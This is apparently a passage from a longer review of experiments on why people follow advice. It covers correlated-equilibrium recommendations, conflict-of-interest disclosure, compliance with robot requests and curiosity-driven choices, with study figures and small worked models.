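A traffic light is an everyday mediator. A driver stops at a red light because the other driver has a green one and will probably keep going. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) studied what happens when the driver at the red light gets a much worse deal.

In one experiment, 288 people in Istanbul played games in which each of two players chose A or B. They earned money only if they chose differently, and the one who chose A earned more. A computer told one of them, picked at random, to choose A and the other to choose B. When A paid 10 Turkish lira and B paid 7, players told to choose B did so 84 percent of the time. The rate fell to 67 percent when B paid 4 lira and 47 percent when it paid 1. When A paid 13 and B paid 1, the rate was 41 percent. Players told to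 choose A followed the recommendation between 87 and 94 percent of the time in all six versions of the game.

Anbarcı and colleagues explain this by a dislike of coming off worse than someone else. Suppose A pays *M*, B pays *n*, and each lira by which you fall behind bothers you as much as losing α lira. If the other player obeys, choosing B is worth *n* − α(*M* − *n*) to you, and refusing leaves you both with nothing. You should therefore obey only if

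$$\alpha \leq \frac{n}{M-n}$$

For payoffs of 10 and 7 the limit is 2.33, which few people would exceed. For 13 and 1 it is only 0.08.

Self-interest may explain some of the refusals, however. In the game with payoffs of 13 and 1, the favoured players chose B about 8 percent of the time, against the recommendation. The other player could therefore expect about 1.08 lira for refusing to choose B, compared with 0.92 for obeying. Refusing also paid better when the payoffs were 10 and 1, but not when they were 7 and 1. Players still refused 42 percent of the time in the 7 and 1 game, so a dislike of unequal payoffs probably mattered too.

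### Building up compliance with ratings

If people doubt that others will follow a recommendation, showing them how it has worked for others might help. In Zhu and Savla (2022), *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, 33 students each made 100 choices between three routes. Each time, a computer recommended a route, chosen so that following the recommendations would minimise each driver's expected travel time if everyone else did the same. The computer also showed the average rating that participants had given its recommendations, and forecast travel times assuming that other drivers would follow the recommendations in proportion to that rating.

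The rating started at 2.5 out of 5 for each participant. By the end of the last participant's session, it had risen to about 4.67, and participants had followed about 87 percent of all recommendations. Higher ratings were associated with more compliance.

But this is weak evidence that ratings create trust. The experimenters told participants to follow the recommendations in proportion to the rating, and paid them up to $10 extra for choosing as earlier participants had. The review slider also started at 5, and 24 of the 33 participants left a review of 5 at least half the time. The other drivers were simulated. The experiment shows that such a system can sustain high compliance, but not whether people would comply without those instructions and payments.

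### When the adviser may have other motives

Most of these recommendations came from a known random process, but surprising advice is harder to judge when the adviser has private information and unknown motives. Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send and don't commit anyone to anything. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, an informed adviser can be honest if their aims are close to the decision-maker's, but the decision-maker should ignore the advice if their aims are too far apart.

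Even an honest adviser may have a reason to lie. In an early version of *Political Correctness*, Morris (1997) modelled an adviser who cares only about the decision-maker's interests but will advise the same person again later. The adviser's reputation matters because it determines whether the decision-maker will listen next time.

In the closed-box example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the adviser is honest. An honest adviser is right 95 percent of the time, while a biased one profits from R and always recommends it. If R hides a dollar and the adviser says "take R", the chance that they are honest falls to 79 percent, because a biased adviser is slightly more likely to say this. If they say "take L", it rises to 100 percent. An honest adviser who knows about the dollar might therefore recommend L so that people believe them when something more important comes up.

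Morris gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but whose honest advice on one policy matches what many racists recommend. Doubts about an adviser's competence can have a similar effect, but only when the advice is very surprising. For example, someone who hears good things about a crazy-sounding investment may keep quiet to avoid looking poorly informed.

In the model with a biased adviser, an honest adviser can tell the truth if the current decision matters enough. If it matters too little compared with future decisions, advice conveys no information. A trusted adviser's advice about a few cents might therefore deserve less attention than their advice about something important.

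### Honest advisers who say too much

*Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) tested whether honest advisers adapt to a wary audience. A seed was in one of three pots in a row, with chances of 45, 35 and 20 percent for pots 1, 2 and 3. The decision-maker knew these chances and earned $16 for watering the pot with the seed, $13 for watering one next to it and $10 for watering one two places away. They watered pot 1 unless they accepted a recommendation to switch. The recommendation had a one-third chance of coming from a person who knew where the seed was and wanted the decision-maker to succeed. Otherwise it came from a computer that always recommended pot 3.

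If human advisers always tell the truth, a recommendation of pot 3 means there is only a 27 percent chance that the seed is in pot 3. Switching to it earns $12.59 on average and staying with pot 1 earns $13.41, so the decision-maker should stay. A recommendation of pot 2 can only have come from a person and is worth following. An adviser who knows that the seed is in pot 3 should therefore recommend pot 2, which gets the decision-maker $13 instead of $10.

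In an average round, about 70 percent of decision-makers accepted pot 2 and refused pot 3. Only 21 percent of advisers toned down their advice accordingly in the first round. By the twentieth, still only 45 percent did, even though they saw after every round how a decision-maker would have responded. But when advisers could choose separate advice for each way the decision-maker might respond, 78 percent toned it down. This suggests that most advisers were willing to be less than fully truthful and able to find the best advice, but hadn't thought about how the decision-maker would react.

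### Advisers who change their minds, and advisers who don't

Decision-makers also make mistakes about motives. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) ran a repeated guessing game with 262 participants. A hidden pot was equally likely to be blue, with three blue balls and two red, or red, with three red balls and two blue. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, an adviser drew three balls, returning each to the pot, and recommended a colour. The guesser then guessed the pot's colour, but learned whether they were right only at the end of the game. In some conditions, the adviser was certain to be unbiased. In others, there was a 20 or 50 percent chance that the adviser earned money whenever the guesser chose one particular colour.

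A guesser with no other information should always follow the advice. Suppose the adviser has a 50 percent chance of being biased. In the first round, an unbiased adviser who reports the majority colour is right about 65 percent of the time, and a biased one is right half the time. Following the advice therefore gives a 57 percent chance of being right, compared with 43 percent for rejecting it. Yet guessers followed only about 75 percent of the recommendations when a human adviser might be biased.

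Guessers were less likely to follow an adviser who had just switched colours or one who kept repeating the same colour. An adviser who switches probably has almost balanced evidence, and one who never switches may be biased, but neither is a reason to reject the advice when there is nothing else to go on. When guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer put them off, but switching still did. Guessers whose advisers had switched more often also thought those advisers more likely to be unbiased. They seem to have seen these advisers as better intentioned but less competent.

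Guessers followed advice more often when it came from a computer program than from a person, by an estimated 6 percentage points overall (standard error 3.5) and 15 points when the adviser was in fact biased. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that this is because people don't suspect a program of hidden motives. However, the programs could be biased with the same probabilities as the human advisers. When a program might be biased, guessers penalised it much less than a human adviser for repeating itself, but almost as much for switching.

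Guessers may also have followed the programs more often partly because the programs gave better advice. Unbiased human advisers relied heavily on the three balls they had just drawn, while unbiased programs used all the draws so far and were designed to make a mistake 10 percent of the time. The experimenters had explained the programs' rules to the guessers, so the guessers knew far more about how the advice was produced than people usually do with a human adviser or an AI chatbot.

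## Do people comply because they trust the adviser, or because refusing is awkward?

Passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island were more willing to follow a man's recommendation when they knew he profited from it, even though his profit gave them a reason to believe it less. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) describes the experiment. A middle-aged man offered 253 passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. They could keep the $5 or exchange it for a mystery lottery that paid between nothing and $10, with an average of $4.72. The man recommended the lottery to most of them, saying he had seen many of the payouts and that it "often pays nicely". He earned an extra 50 cents whenever someone chose it, but he told only some passengers about this bonus.

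| What the man said | Took the lottery | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Recommended the lottery | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Mentioned some risk, then recommended it | 17% | 22% | 12% |
| Mentioned his bonus, then recommended it | 42% | 47% | 29% |

Passengers who heard about the bonus were twice as likely to follow the advice as those who heard only the recommendation, although they trusted the man less. They rated him 4.75 on a 7-point scale of whether he had avoided putting his own interests above theirs, compared with 5.19 from the other passengers he advised. They didn't find the lottery any more reputable either, so a higher opinion of it probably doesn't explain why more of them followed the advice.

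The researchers think the bonus changed what a refusal would mean. A passenger who turns down a lottery might just dislike gambling. But once the man has mentioned his bonus, turning it down can look like an accusation that he is biased, and some people would rather take the lottery than seem to accuse him. The researchers call this worry insinuation anxiety.

The ferry experiment supports this explanation only weakly. Passengers who heard about the bonus reported slightly more of this anxiety (2.89 against 2.59), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The effects on both anxiety and choices appeared among women but not men, which the researchers hadn't predicted. Women who heard about the bonus also felt more pressure to help the man, so it's unclear which feeling affected their choices. Passengers reported these feelings after choosing, and some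 may have been trying to explain what they had just done. One of the researchers was more definite in the Los Angeles Times article *Why you find it so hard to resist taking bad advice*, writing that passengers complied because refusing would have insinuated that the man was biased.

In three experiments in the same paper, people imagined being a patient whose doctor recommends a treatment. When the doctor disclosed a personal interest in the treatment, participants trusted the doctor less and worried more about appearing to call the doctor biased. They were no more likely to say they would follow the advice, and in two of the experiments they were less likely to. The researchers suggest that people who only imagine refusing underestimate how uncomfortable it would be. If so, asking people what they would do is a poor way to measure social pressure.

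### Refusing to someone's face

The man on the ferry claimed to know something about the lottery, so passengers who followed his advice could have been relying on that claim. Earlier experiments by the same three researchers, described in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), mostly removed that possibility. Members of the public chose between two rolls of a die, A and B, with a different prize for each number. In a pre-test, 98 percent preferred A. Its gift vouchers were worth $15 more in total, so choosing B cost about $2.50 on average. In five of the six experiments, choosers saw the full list of prizes and had nothing to learn from an adviser.

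Each chooser received written advice from a stranger, who then watched them decide. When the stranger won a prize whatever happened, 93 percent of choosers took A. In the other conditions, the stranger could win a prize only if the chooser took B, and usually recommended B. Of the choosers advised to take B, 53 percent did so when the stranger did not disclose the conflict of interest, and 81 percent did so when the stranger disclosed it. In a second experiment, better prizes raised the average cost of choosing B to about $5, and 36 percent followed the advice without disclosure and 82 percent with it.

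Sah and colleagues argue that people granted this apparent favour reluctantly. In the first experiment, choosers who knew about the conflict of interest were less pleased with their choice and felt more uncomfortable about refusing. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, because it resembles giving money to a beggar you would have crossed the street to avoid. It differs slightly from insinuation anxiety, which supposedly affected people on the ferry, because the worry is about seeming unhelpful rather than distrustful.

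Choosers' willingness to follow the advice depended heavily on how they found out about the stranger's interest. When the stranger told them in person, 92 percent of those advised to take B did so. The figure was 72 percent when the experimenters told them and said that the stranger knew they had been told, and 47 percent when the stranger didn't know. Simply wanting the stranger to win something shouldn't produce these differences, since choosers in the last group could help the stranger just as much as the others could. But in that group, refusing would not look like a deliberate snub.

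Another experiment varied whether the stranger was still there when the chooser decided:

| | Stranger watching | Stranger gone |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict not disclosed | 28% took B | 15% took B |
| Conflict disclosed | 88% took B | 59% took B |

Choosers who had decided in front of the stranger could change their minds after the stranger left. Among those who knew about the conflict, the share choosing B fell from 88 to 50 percent. Nobody who had followed the advice without knowing about the conflict changed their mind.

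These results show that being watched matters, but it explains only part of the effect, since disclosure raised the share choosing B from 15 to 59 percent even when people chose in private. The choice wasn't completely private, because the stranger would learn of it several days later, when a $5 voucher did or didn't arrive. Some choosers may also have felt they ought to help, whether or not anyone was watching.

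The row without disclosure is more relevant to Carla, who takes R because refusing would be awkward, since the trusted adviser in the two-box example has no bonus. In that row, the stranger's presence raised compliance from 15 to 28 percent, but with about 25 people in each group, the difference is only about three people. Choosers in these two groups didn't report significantly different levels of pressure. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that refusing is awkward when the adviser obviously wants something, but little that it is awkward otherwise.

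All of these advisers were strangers whom the choosers would probably never meet again. Refusing a friend's advice could be more awkward, because people have more to lose by offending someone they know. *Insinuation Anxiety* cites a study in which dental patients who had known their dentist longer chose more expensive treatment. But those patients may also have had better reasons to trust their dentist, so the study doesn't separate trust from awkwardness.

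The last die-roll experiment was the most similar to the closed boxes, because rolling a six won a mystery gift that only the adviser could identify. B's gift was two chocolate bars and A's was one, and advisers often told choosers, truthfully, that B's was twice as good. Of those advised to take B, 64 percent did so without disclosure and 87 percent with it. People seem to have followed the advice partly for what it might tell them about the gift, and more often when they also felt pressure to help. A high rate of compliance can therefore reflect both motives, even in the same person.

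### Odd requests from a robot

People do strange things when a robot asks, even though offending a robot is a less obvious worry. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house, supposedly for lunch with a friend. The friend wasn't home, and a domestic robot received them instead. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it did something other than what they had selected and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

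The robot then asked participants to do four unusual things: throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in to the friend's account with a password it gave them. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice.

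Participants who saw the faults rated the robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Most participants in both conditions followed the requests. Compliance differed significantly by the kind of request, in particular by whether its effects could be undone. Participants could retrieve letters from a bin, for example, but not orange juice poured into soil. Forty people is a small sample for showing that faults don't matter. For the orange juice request, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the two conditions.

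The participants' own explanations in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* mostly don't sound like trust. Twenty-six people (65 percent) said, in effect, that they were just following instructions, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Eight (20 percent) mentioned the experiment or said they wouldn't normally behave like this. Six (15 percent) expressed regret, including one who thought in hindsight that the letters shouldn't have gone in the bin.

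The 20 percent is probably too low, because the researchers didn't ask participants directly whether they had complied because they were in an experiment (a demand effect). A participant who seems embarrassed to refuse a robot may instead be embarrassed to disrupt the study. Some participants saw the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer. Others brought up Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed orders to give someone what they believed were electric shocks. Washburn and colleagues write in their summary that nobody cited the robot's authority as a reason, but these remarks suggest that some participants were thinking about authority.

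Trust also played some part. One participant assumed that someone had programmed the robot "to do the right thing". People can believe this even of a robot that drives badly, because steering and knowing a household's wishes are different skills, and the friend might really want the letters thrown away. But participants also had very little to lose by complying, since the plant and the letters belonged to a character in a story.

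Washburn and colleagues suggest that people may also comply because they have already agreed to take part in the study, and agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They cite a classic experiment in which women who had first answered a few questions by telephone were twice as likely to agree to let a survey team into their homes. On this account, participants who pour the juice are being consistent with their earlier decision to help, and need not have any opinion of the robot.

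In their own experiment, students in a university library followed a delivery robot carrying packages. On one route, it stopped in front of an emergency exit, beeped and waited for a minute, and nobody opened the door. This is weak evidence of a limit to compliance, because the robot never asked them to open it, and participants said they weren't sure what it wanted. When the robot nudged the door instead, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning.

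### Asking why people complied

Researchers often treat compliance with a robot as a measure of trust and then ask participants whether they trusted it. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) thought this question might suggest the answer, so in *More Than Trust* they asked "Why did you comply?" instead.

In the first of three pilot studies, 46 people recruited at a university watched videos of a robot approaching the camera and giving an instruction. They then said whether they would obey and why. One robot, TIAGo, had a partly human shape, and the other, a Turtlebot, was a small box on wheels. The figures are the shares who said they would comply:

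| Scenario | TIAGo | Turtlebot |
|---|---|---|
| A fire alarm is sounding, and the robot asks the person to follow it to the assembly point | 93% | 79% |
| The robot asks for a driving licence or other ID and tells the person to put it on the robot's back | 25% | 38% |
| The robot says that a cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the person to unplug its internet cable | 66% | 88% |

The more human-looking robot did better only in the fire scenario. Some participants thought its broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, and doubted that the small robot was up to the job. In the other scenarios, the small robot's harmless appearance seems to have helped. One person said its cute shape made it seem trustworthy. People also mentioned smooth movement and a suitable voice.

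Other reasons had little to do with how the robot behaved. Some participants made up an explanation for the request, such as that the robot was checking whether visitors were supposed to be in the building. The researchers suspect people did this to justify a decision they wanted to make or had already made. Others compared the robot with ones they knew from films or home. One was ready to listen because it resembled the intelligent little robots in *Star Wars*.

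In each of the other two pilot studies, 50 people responded to the same scenarios online. In one study, participants ranked assurances the robot could give, such as statistics or a colleague's experience. For the fire and the cable, the most common first choice was simply to repeat the instruction. For the ID, people preferred background on why the robot was asking. In the other study, participants said whether they would comply, and then whether they would if a specialist, such as a security guard, had sent the robot. Mentioning the specialist raised agreement from 26 to 38 percent for the ID and from 32 to 44 percent for the cable, but it made some people more suspicious by reminding them that the robot could be lying.

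Only 32 percent of the online participants would have unplugged the cable without this assurance, compared with 66 and 88 percent of those who saw the videos. The two groups came from different places and received the request in different forms, so the reason for the gap is unclear, but the gap suggests the exact percentages mean little. Nobody in any of the three studies had to hand over an ID, leave a building or turn down a robot standing in front of them. And if people underestimate the discomfort of refusing, as the ferry experiment's researchers suspect, these interviews would miss much of the social pressure.

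Some of the reasons may also not be alternatives to trust. Someone who follows a robot because it looks professional believes, perhaps on poor evidence, that it is competent, which is trust in the sense used here even if the person never uses the word. Weerawardhana and colleagues make a better case with the answers about the fire. One participant had no idea where else to go and concluded "my only option is to follow". A person in that position needs only to think the robot is slightly more likely than chance to know the way.

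### Following a robot out of a smoky building

Weerawardhana and colleagues use such answers to criticise an experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot first led participants to a meeting room, making navigation errors on the way for some of them. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and a fire alarm went off. The robot pointed towards an exit that participants hadn't used, and all of them followed its directions, even those who had seen it make mistakes. Researchers often cite this as evidence that people trust robots too much.

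One criticism is that Robinette and colleagues explicitly asked participants afterwards whether their decision to use the robot showed that they trusted it. This may have encouraged people to say yes and hidden their other reasons. The question can't explain why they followed the robot, though, since they were asked only after they had done so.

The more serious objection is that trust requires a choice. In John Lee and Katrina See's widely used account of trust in automation, a person who trusts makes a risky choice. Participants in a smoky building had reason to feel at risk, but Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that they may have felt they had no real alternative to following a machine that seemed to know more than they did. The researchers think the ID request is a better test, because people clearly can refuse and may lose something if they agree.

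Participants could also have left through the doorway they came in by, but only about a third of them noticed it, according to Washburn and colleagues. The rest had no other exit in mind, so the robot's advice wasn't surprising to them in the sense defined earlier. Those who noticed the doorway and still followed the robot are better evidence of excessive trust, although they may have thought the robot knew where the fire was.

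The experimenters considered several other explanations, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reported. Participants may have known they weren't in real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. In later trials, the robot made errors during the emergency, which persuaded some people not to follow it. Others still went where it pointed, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. They may have done so out of politeness or a sense of obligation, or because they believed the robot knew about a way through.

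### When the adviser shows trust first

An adviser's trust in the person they advise can also matter. In the experiments by Haran and Weisel described earlier, participants gave more credence to advisers who had first trusted them with all ten points in a money game. This was reliance if participants expected better advice from a generous person, but they might only have been returning a kindness.

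Participants in these experiments had little reason to feel awkward about refusing. The advisers had given their advice in an earlier session, so nobody was watching, and they earned a bonus for accurate advice whether or not it was followed. Participants could also return a generous adviser's favour directly by sending points back at the end, and on average they returned 40 percent of them. If following the advice were another way to return the favour, the participants who sent back the most points would probably also follow it the most. Haran and Weisel found a modest correlation of this kind in the experiment with coloured grids, but none in the others.

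A further experiment, with 609 people, separated gratitude from impressions of the adviser. In the first group, participants took advice from someone who had been generous or stingy to them. In the second, they had only watched the adviser being generous or stingy to somebody else. In the third, one person was generous or stingy to them and a different person advised them. Generosity increased the weight participants gave to the advice by 0.76 standard deviations in the first group and 0.43 in the second. It had no significant effect in the third, so being treated well doesn't simply make people more open to advice from anyone.

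The second group had received nothing from the adviser, so they had nothing to repay. They also thought that the generous advisers had been accurate more often. This suggests that people treat generosity as a sign of competence, which would make their behaviour a form of reliance. The effect was larger in the first group, where reciprocity may also have played a part, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Generosity still predicted advice-taking after the researchers controlled for how accurate participants thought the adviser was. Some of its influence therefore seems to come from something other than belief in the adviser's skill, unless the single question about accuracy did not fully measure that belief.

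Reliance of this kind can be a mistake. In another version of the hidden-numbers task, participants saw ten numbers and some advisers saw only five. The best weight to give these advisers' estimates was about 0.31. Participants with a generous adviser gave significantly more, while those with a stingy adviser came close to the right weight. When advisers saw twenty numbers, the best weight was 0.72. Both groups gave that advice too little weight, but those with a generous adviser came closer.

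Participants also credited generous advisers with more accurate answers, although the advice was identical. When advisers had seen five numbers, participants credited the generous ones with 4.79 correct answers out of eight and the others with 3.45. Sending someone ten points in a game is no evidence of how many numbers an adviser has seen. A decision-maker might likewise take R, sincerely expecting a hidden dollar, because a friend who has always been generous recommends it, even though the friend has never looked inside the box.

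## How much can curiosity explain?

Ben took R because he was curious to look inside, even though he expected to find nothing extra. He may simply have wanted to know what R held, with no use for the answer. Or he may have wanted to find out whether the adviser is any good, which would be useful if the adviser has more advice to give.

### Why "take R" makes people curious

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as the feeling of deprivation people get when they notice a gap in their knowledge. He meant this information-gap theory to explain why curiosity can be intense but brief, why it makes people impulsive, and why the answer so often disappoints them.

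On this account, people become curious only when they notice that they don't know something. Without advice, R is just the box with less money showing, and few people would wonder about it. Hearing "take R" makes them wonder what the adviser knows. An explanation would answer that question immediately, and "take L" would never raise it. Trust should make people more curious. A stranger who says "take R" may just be guessing, but that explanation is less satisfying when the adviser usually knows what they are talking about.

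*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the theory, which distinguishes curiosity from two other reasons for wanting information. People may need information to make a decision, or they may want to enjoy good news and avoid thinking about bad news. Someone who looks inside R hoping for a pleasant surprise may therefore not be curious in the strict sense.

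### Accepting pain for useless answers

Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested whether people would expose themselves to something unpleasant just to find out what would happen. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes how 54 students waited for what they thought was the real experiment. While they waited, they could click ten pens supposedly left over from another study. Some students had five green pens, which were harmless, and five red ones, which gave an electric shock. The others had ten yellow pens and knew only that some of them gave shocks. Students with yellow pens clicked about five on average, while those with red and green pens clicked about three.

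Students who wanted to try both a pen that gave a shock and one that didn't would have needed more clicks if all the pens were yellow. But this explains only part of the difference, because if half the yellow pens gave shocks, finding one of each would take 2.7 clicks on average instead of two. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* describes a second experiment that dealt with this problem by giving every student ten pens of each colour. They clicked 42 percent of the yellow pens and 14 percent of the others. Boredom could explain why students clicked pens at all, but not why they preferred the yellow ones.

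In a third experiment, students could click 48 buttons that played either running water or nails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most of the labels hid which sound would play, and about 28 when most revealed it. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In another experiment, online participants could uncover pictures of unpleasant insects, and they uncovered fewer if they first had to predict how they would feel about uncovering them.

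The students with the pens had little else to do, but in *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023), people had to choose between accepting pain and not knowing what they had won. Forty participants watched 96 coin flips. Before each flip, they saw the two amounts they could win, but not which side of the coin paid which amount. They could find out by accepting a few seconds of painful heat on the forearm. If they refused, they saw how the coin landed but not what they had won. The researchers told them that their winnings would count either way, and refusing didn't save any time.

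Participants accepted the highest level of pain, which averaged about 46°C, nearly half the time. They were more willing to accept pain when the two amounts were further apart, which fits curiosity because there was more to find out. They were also more willing when the amounts were larger on average, which could reflect the pleasure of good news. Scores on a curiosity questionnaire did not predict their choices. When the pain was low, more anxious participants chose to know more often, so some may have been seeking relief from uncertainty.

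People also pay for information they can't use. In *Real or bogus*, a study of susceptibility to phishing, 55 percent of participants were willing to pay to learn which lottery had determined their earnings. FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021) found in *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity* that people would pay to learn what they could have won by choosing differently, even though this led to regret. The same curiosity could affect someone who takes L and wonders about R.

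Curiosity can therefore plausibly outweigh five cents. *Metacognition of curiosity* reports that people underestimate how much useless information will tempt them. Asking people to imagine the two boxes could therefore make curiosity look less important than it is, just as it may hide how awkward it is to refuse.

### Testing the adviser

Looking inside R is more than idle curiosity if the same adviser will be back. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the adviser is worth heeding, and that taking R will settle the question. Suppose also that a good adviser's help would gain the decision-maker 10 cents on each of ten later choices. Leaving aside anything that R may hold, the trial is worth

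$$T = 0.10 \times 10 \times 10 = 10 \text{ cents}$$

Since it costs only five cents, it makes sense to take R even though the adviser is probably no good. With five later choices, the trial would only break even. The decision rule given earlier covered a single choice, so it had no term for this. For repeated choices it becomes

$$G + Q + S + T > C$$

A test is valuable only if the result could change what a person does later. Someone who would follow the adviser whatever the result, or would never follow them, learns nothing they can use.

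One trial also seldom settles the question. In the earlier example with the uncertain adviser, finding no dollar in R left the decision-maker almost as unsure as before. And people don't always learn from the results. For example, students stayed with the charlatan despite repeated feedback.

In a one-shot experiment, *T* is zero, but participants may still behave as if they were going to meet the adviser again, because in everyday life they usually do. *Metacognition of curiosity* mentions a similar explanation for curiosity in general, that people may have come to want useless information because information is so often useful. A habit of testing advisers is therefore hard to distinguish from curiosity.

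### When the advice is to explore

*Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) reports data from 587 people in the UK who made 70 choices among ten boxes in each of several tasks. Each box gave a different number of points on average, and the amount varied from one draw to the next. Trying an unfamiliar box could help participants score more later, so they had to decide when to explore boxes they knew little about and when to exploit the best one they had found.

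Everyone first completed three tasks alone. For the next three, one group continued without help, while the others saw an algorithm's recommendation before each choice. The algorithm gave every box a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated average} + \varphi \times \text{uncertainty}$$

The algorithm then recommended the box with the highest score. The number φ determined how much it favoured exploring, and was 0.4, 1.4 or 3.3 depending on the group.

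Suppose a participant has opened one box three times and the algorithm estimates its average at 60 points, with an uncertainty of 5. An unopened box has an estimated average of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. With φ at 0.4, the familiar box scores 62 and the unopened one 54. With φ at 3.3, they score 76.5 and 83, so the algorithm recommends the unopened box. Like "take R", this advice seems to give up something now, in this case about 10 points, but the participant might discover a better box to use for the rest of the task.

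In simulations, the algorithms with the lowest and highest φ earned the same average, about 61 points per choice. People responded to them very differently:

| Algorithm | φ | Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 | Average points per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 0.4 | 57 | 60.4 |
| Balanced | 1.4 | 54 | 60.8 |
| Explorative | 3.3 | 35 | 60.0 |
| No advice | – | – | 58.9 |

Counting matches exaggerates the difference, because an exploitative algorithm often recommends the box that people would have picked anyway. Bao and colleagues also estimated how much more appealing a box became when the algorithm recommended it. People were still most inclined, on average, to follow the exploitative algorithm by this measure. Participants who explored a lot on their own were the most willing to follow advice to explore less, and gained the most from receiving advice.

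The researchers suggest that people took consistency as a sign of expertise and saw exploration as randomness. Participants also rated the explorative algorithm as less helpful. Ignoring its advice may have made it look even worse, since it kept recommending boxes the participant hadn't tried. However, the journal version, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration* (2025), reports that people were reluctant to follow advice to explore whether or not they had ignored the same recommendation before.

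If surprising advice generally made people want to see what would happen, they should have followed the explorative algorithm more readily. But the researchers had told participants that the algorithm had only the information they had. An odd recommendation couldn't reflect anything hidden from them, so it may not have created the kind of gap that "take R" does. The result counts more heavily against the idea that people routinely accept a small loss now to learn something useful. Many were reluctant to do so even when an algorithm recommended which option to explore and they had dozens of choices left to make.

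### What curiosity predicts and trust doesn't

An experimenter could separate these motives by changing what the decision-maker will see and whether the adviser will return. The table shows how each change should affect the share of people who take R:

| Change to the experiment | Expecting a gain from R | Wanting to know | Testing the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's contents go into the decision-maker's account, but they never learn the amount | No change | Fewer take R | Fewer take R |
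| The experimenter will open both boxes, whichever one they take | No change | Fewer take R | Fewer take R |
| The adviser will advise them on ten more choices | No change | No change | More take R |

Hiding the contents could also reduce trust, because an adviser has less reason to be careful when nobody can check the advice. To avoid this, the experimenter could tell the decision-maker that the adviser didn't know the contents would stay hidden.

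The closest existing test did not involve an adviser. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) ran seven experiments in which people chose between a safer option and a riskier one. Participants made the same choice ten times in a row, with or without seeing the results. When they knew in advance that they would see the result of whichever option they chose, they took more risks from the first choice, before they had any results to learn from. In one experiment, the odds of taking the risky option roughly doubled. The researchers attribute this to curiosity, since choosing a sure amount would have told participants nothing new.

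Participants also took more risks when they knew they would see the results of both options. Curiosity can't explain this, because they would see the risky option's result whichever they chose. Nasioulas and colleagues suggest that they wanted to avoid the regret of seeing a prize they had turned down. The effect of expecting to see both results grew with the risky option's chance of winning. At a 10 percent chance, it almost disappeared, while expecting to see only the chosen result still increased risk-taking. A hidden dollar in R is similarly unlikely, so opening both boxes should remove much of the curiosity without adding much regret.

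In *Buying and selling exchange goods*, an earlier study, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and van Dijk (2005) measured how much curiosity changed the prices people set. They gave some students a chip worth a random amount between €0.90 and €2.70. Owners who would never learn the chip's value if they sold it wanted at least €1.97 for it on average, while those who would learn it either way wanted €1.85. The 12-cent difference is more than Ben's five cents, but the groups had at most 17 people each. The difference was not significant for potential buyers, who on average offered slightly less when buying was the only way to find out. Someone choosing between two boxes doesn't own either yet, so they may be more like a buyer.

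Evidence that curiosity can override the wish to avoid regret is also mixed. Leukel (2013), in *Regret and Curiosity in Food Choice*, tried to extend an earlier finding of this effect but found no statistical support for it among 126 people.

If people take R out of curiosity, we might also expect fewer to take it after the first trial, depending on what they learn from that trial. Participants in the experiments on risk were still taking more risks on the tenth choice, and those in the heat experiment accepted pain about as often in later blocks as in earlier ones. Each gamble or coin flip gave them something new to find out. But curiosity should fall sharply if the decision-maker gets the same R again, or if they only wanted to know whether the adviser had a secret. Someone who took R because they trusted an adviser with a long record should lose only a little trust after one empty box.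 A sudden drop in compliance would therefore point to curiosity or testing, unless people had trusted the adviser only just enough to take R.

*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* provides some evidence of such a drop. Participants could give themselves electric shocks while sitting with their thoughts, and fewer did so in the study that let them try each strength of shock beforehand. But this compares two separate studies, and participants showed no clear preference for shocks of random strength, although the experiments with pens suggest they would. Many said in interviews afterwards that they had been curious or had distrusted the set-up.

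No experiment on advice appears to have kept the advice the same while varying whether people would see what the recommended option held. Researchers have mostly inferred curiosity from what people did or how they explained it. Someone who opens R and then says "I just wanted to see" may have had Ben's motive, may have been testing the adviser, or may have hoped to find a dollar and would now rather not admit it.

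## Why do people act on advice or predictions that cannot help them?

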